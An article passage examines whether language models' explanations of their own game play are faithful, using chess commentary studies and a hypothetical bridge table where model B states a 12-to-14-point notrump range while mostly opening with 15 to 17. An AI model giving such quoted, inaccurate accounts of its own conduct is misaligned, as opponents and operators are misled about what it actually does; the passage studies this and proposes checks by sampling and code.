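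Thirty students also tried puzzles from a book of chess tactics. They averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with o3's texts and 0.53 with the book's own solutions. When the opponent always made the expected reply, they averaged 0.60 with o3's texts and 0.57 with the book's solutions. These differences are small compared with the variation among the students, but Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 covered the main line well and the alternatives less well. A bridge opponent often needs to know the alternatives, because a call's meaning depends on the calls the player rejected.

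Text alone may also convey too little of what a game engine computes for a language model to explain its play well. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, trained two versions of a language model to work with a chess engine. One received the engine's best moves and evaluations as text. The other also received a compressed form of the engine's internal numbers. An automatic judge gave the second version's game commentary a score of 0.75, compared with 0.40 for the text-only version, and twelve skilled players preferred its comments in 72 percent of comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the internal numbers, most of the advantage disappeared, so the model was using them.

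The players rated the comments as differing more in insight than in accuracy, and neither rating shows whether a comment gave the engine's actual reasons for a move. Not knowing those reasons matters less in bridge, because a developer can find out what a call means by sampling, without looking inside the program.

### "It shows 12 to 14 points"

Suppose two language models, A and B, enter a bridge tournament, each partnered with a copy of itself. When asked about an opening bid of one notrump, both answer that it shows a balanced hand with 12 to 14 points. This is a standard range in Britain, and either model could have taken the sentence from any of many books.

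Their operators deal each model 10,000 random hands as dealer, with exactly the instructions and settings it will have in the match. They let ordinary software count the points, since a language model may miscount its own. About 4,750 of the hands are balanced, and the results might look like this:

| Balanced hands with | Number dealt | A opens one notrump | B opens one notrump |
|---|---|---|---|
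| 0 to 11 points | 3,100 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 to 14 points | 980 | 940 | 60 |
| 15 to 17 points | 480 | 5 | 440 |
| 18 or more points | 190 | 0 | 0 |

A's statement accurately describes its bids. Only 10 of its 950 openings break it, and A makes the bid on nearly every hand that fits the statement. B gave the same answer word for word, but 440 of its 500 openings are too strong to fit it. B bids in the American style, but its answer is quoted from a British book.

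The replies would also reveal what B's bid means. If B's copy holds 10 points and bids three notrump at once, it is bidding as though the opener had at least 15, because game usually takes 25 points between the two hands. Law 40 entitles opponents to know what the partner can infer, so the correct explanation of B's bid is mainly 15 to 17 points, with a warning about the weaker hands.

A might also be quoting a book that its bidding happens to follow. To find out, its developers could train it further on auctions in which one notrump shows 10 to 12 points, without ever stating the range in words, and then ask again. If the bids change but the answer doesn't, the answer never depended on the bids. Under the laws of bridge, the source of a true statement doesn't matter, but it should matter to the operators, because a quotation can become false after the next update without any change in its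 wording.

Quoted explanations are most likely to be right about the parts of a game that people have written about most. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* reports that in a contest between language models, the best ones often played like regular human players before any shared cards appeared, which is the stage of poker with the best-documented strategy. In bridge, a language model might similarly follow its stated system in the opening bids, then depart from it in long auctions that no book covers.

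An operator can make the statement true by writing the range into the model's instructions and adding a few lines of code that reject any one notrump opening outside it. Language models can also write the whole bidding policy as code, as in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, so that the range is part of the code that chooses the bid.

The same sentence can be wrong when a language model describes someone else's bids. The self-taught program of Tian and colleagues opened one notrump with 12 to 17 points. In a log of 50 deals, the same as the number of episodes Admoni and colleagues had, the dealer would make the bid about seven times, and about five of those hands would have 12 to 14 points. A language model that has learned the British range of 12 to 14 could easily report it and treat the two stronger hands as exceptions, which would misdescribe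 a third of the program's one notrump openings.

Developers could make this less likely by having software tabulate thousands of openings first and using the language model only to put the table into words. They could also replace the name of the bid with a label like "action 5", so that the name doesn't prompt the model to repeat a textbook sentence. They would still test the description on new deals, as they would one written by a person.
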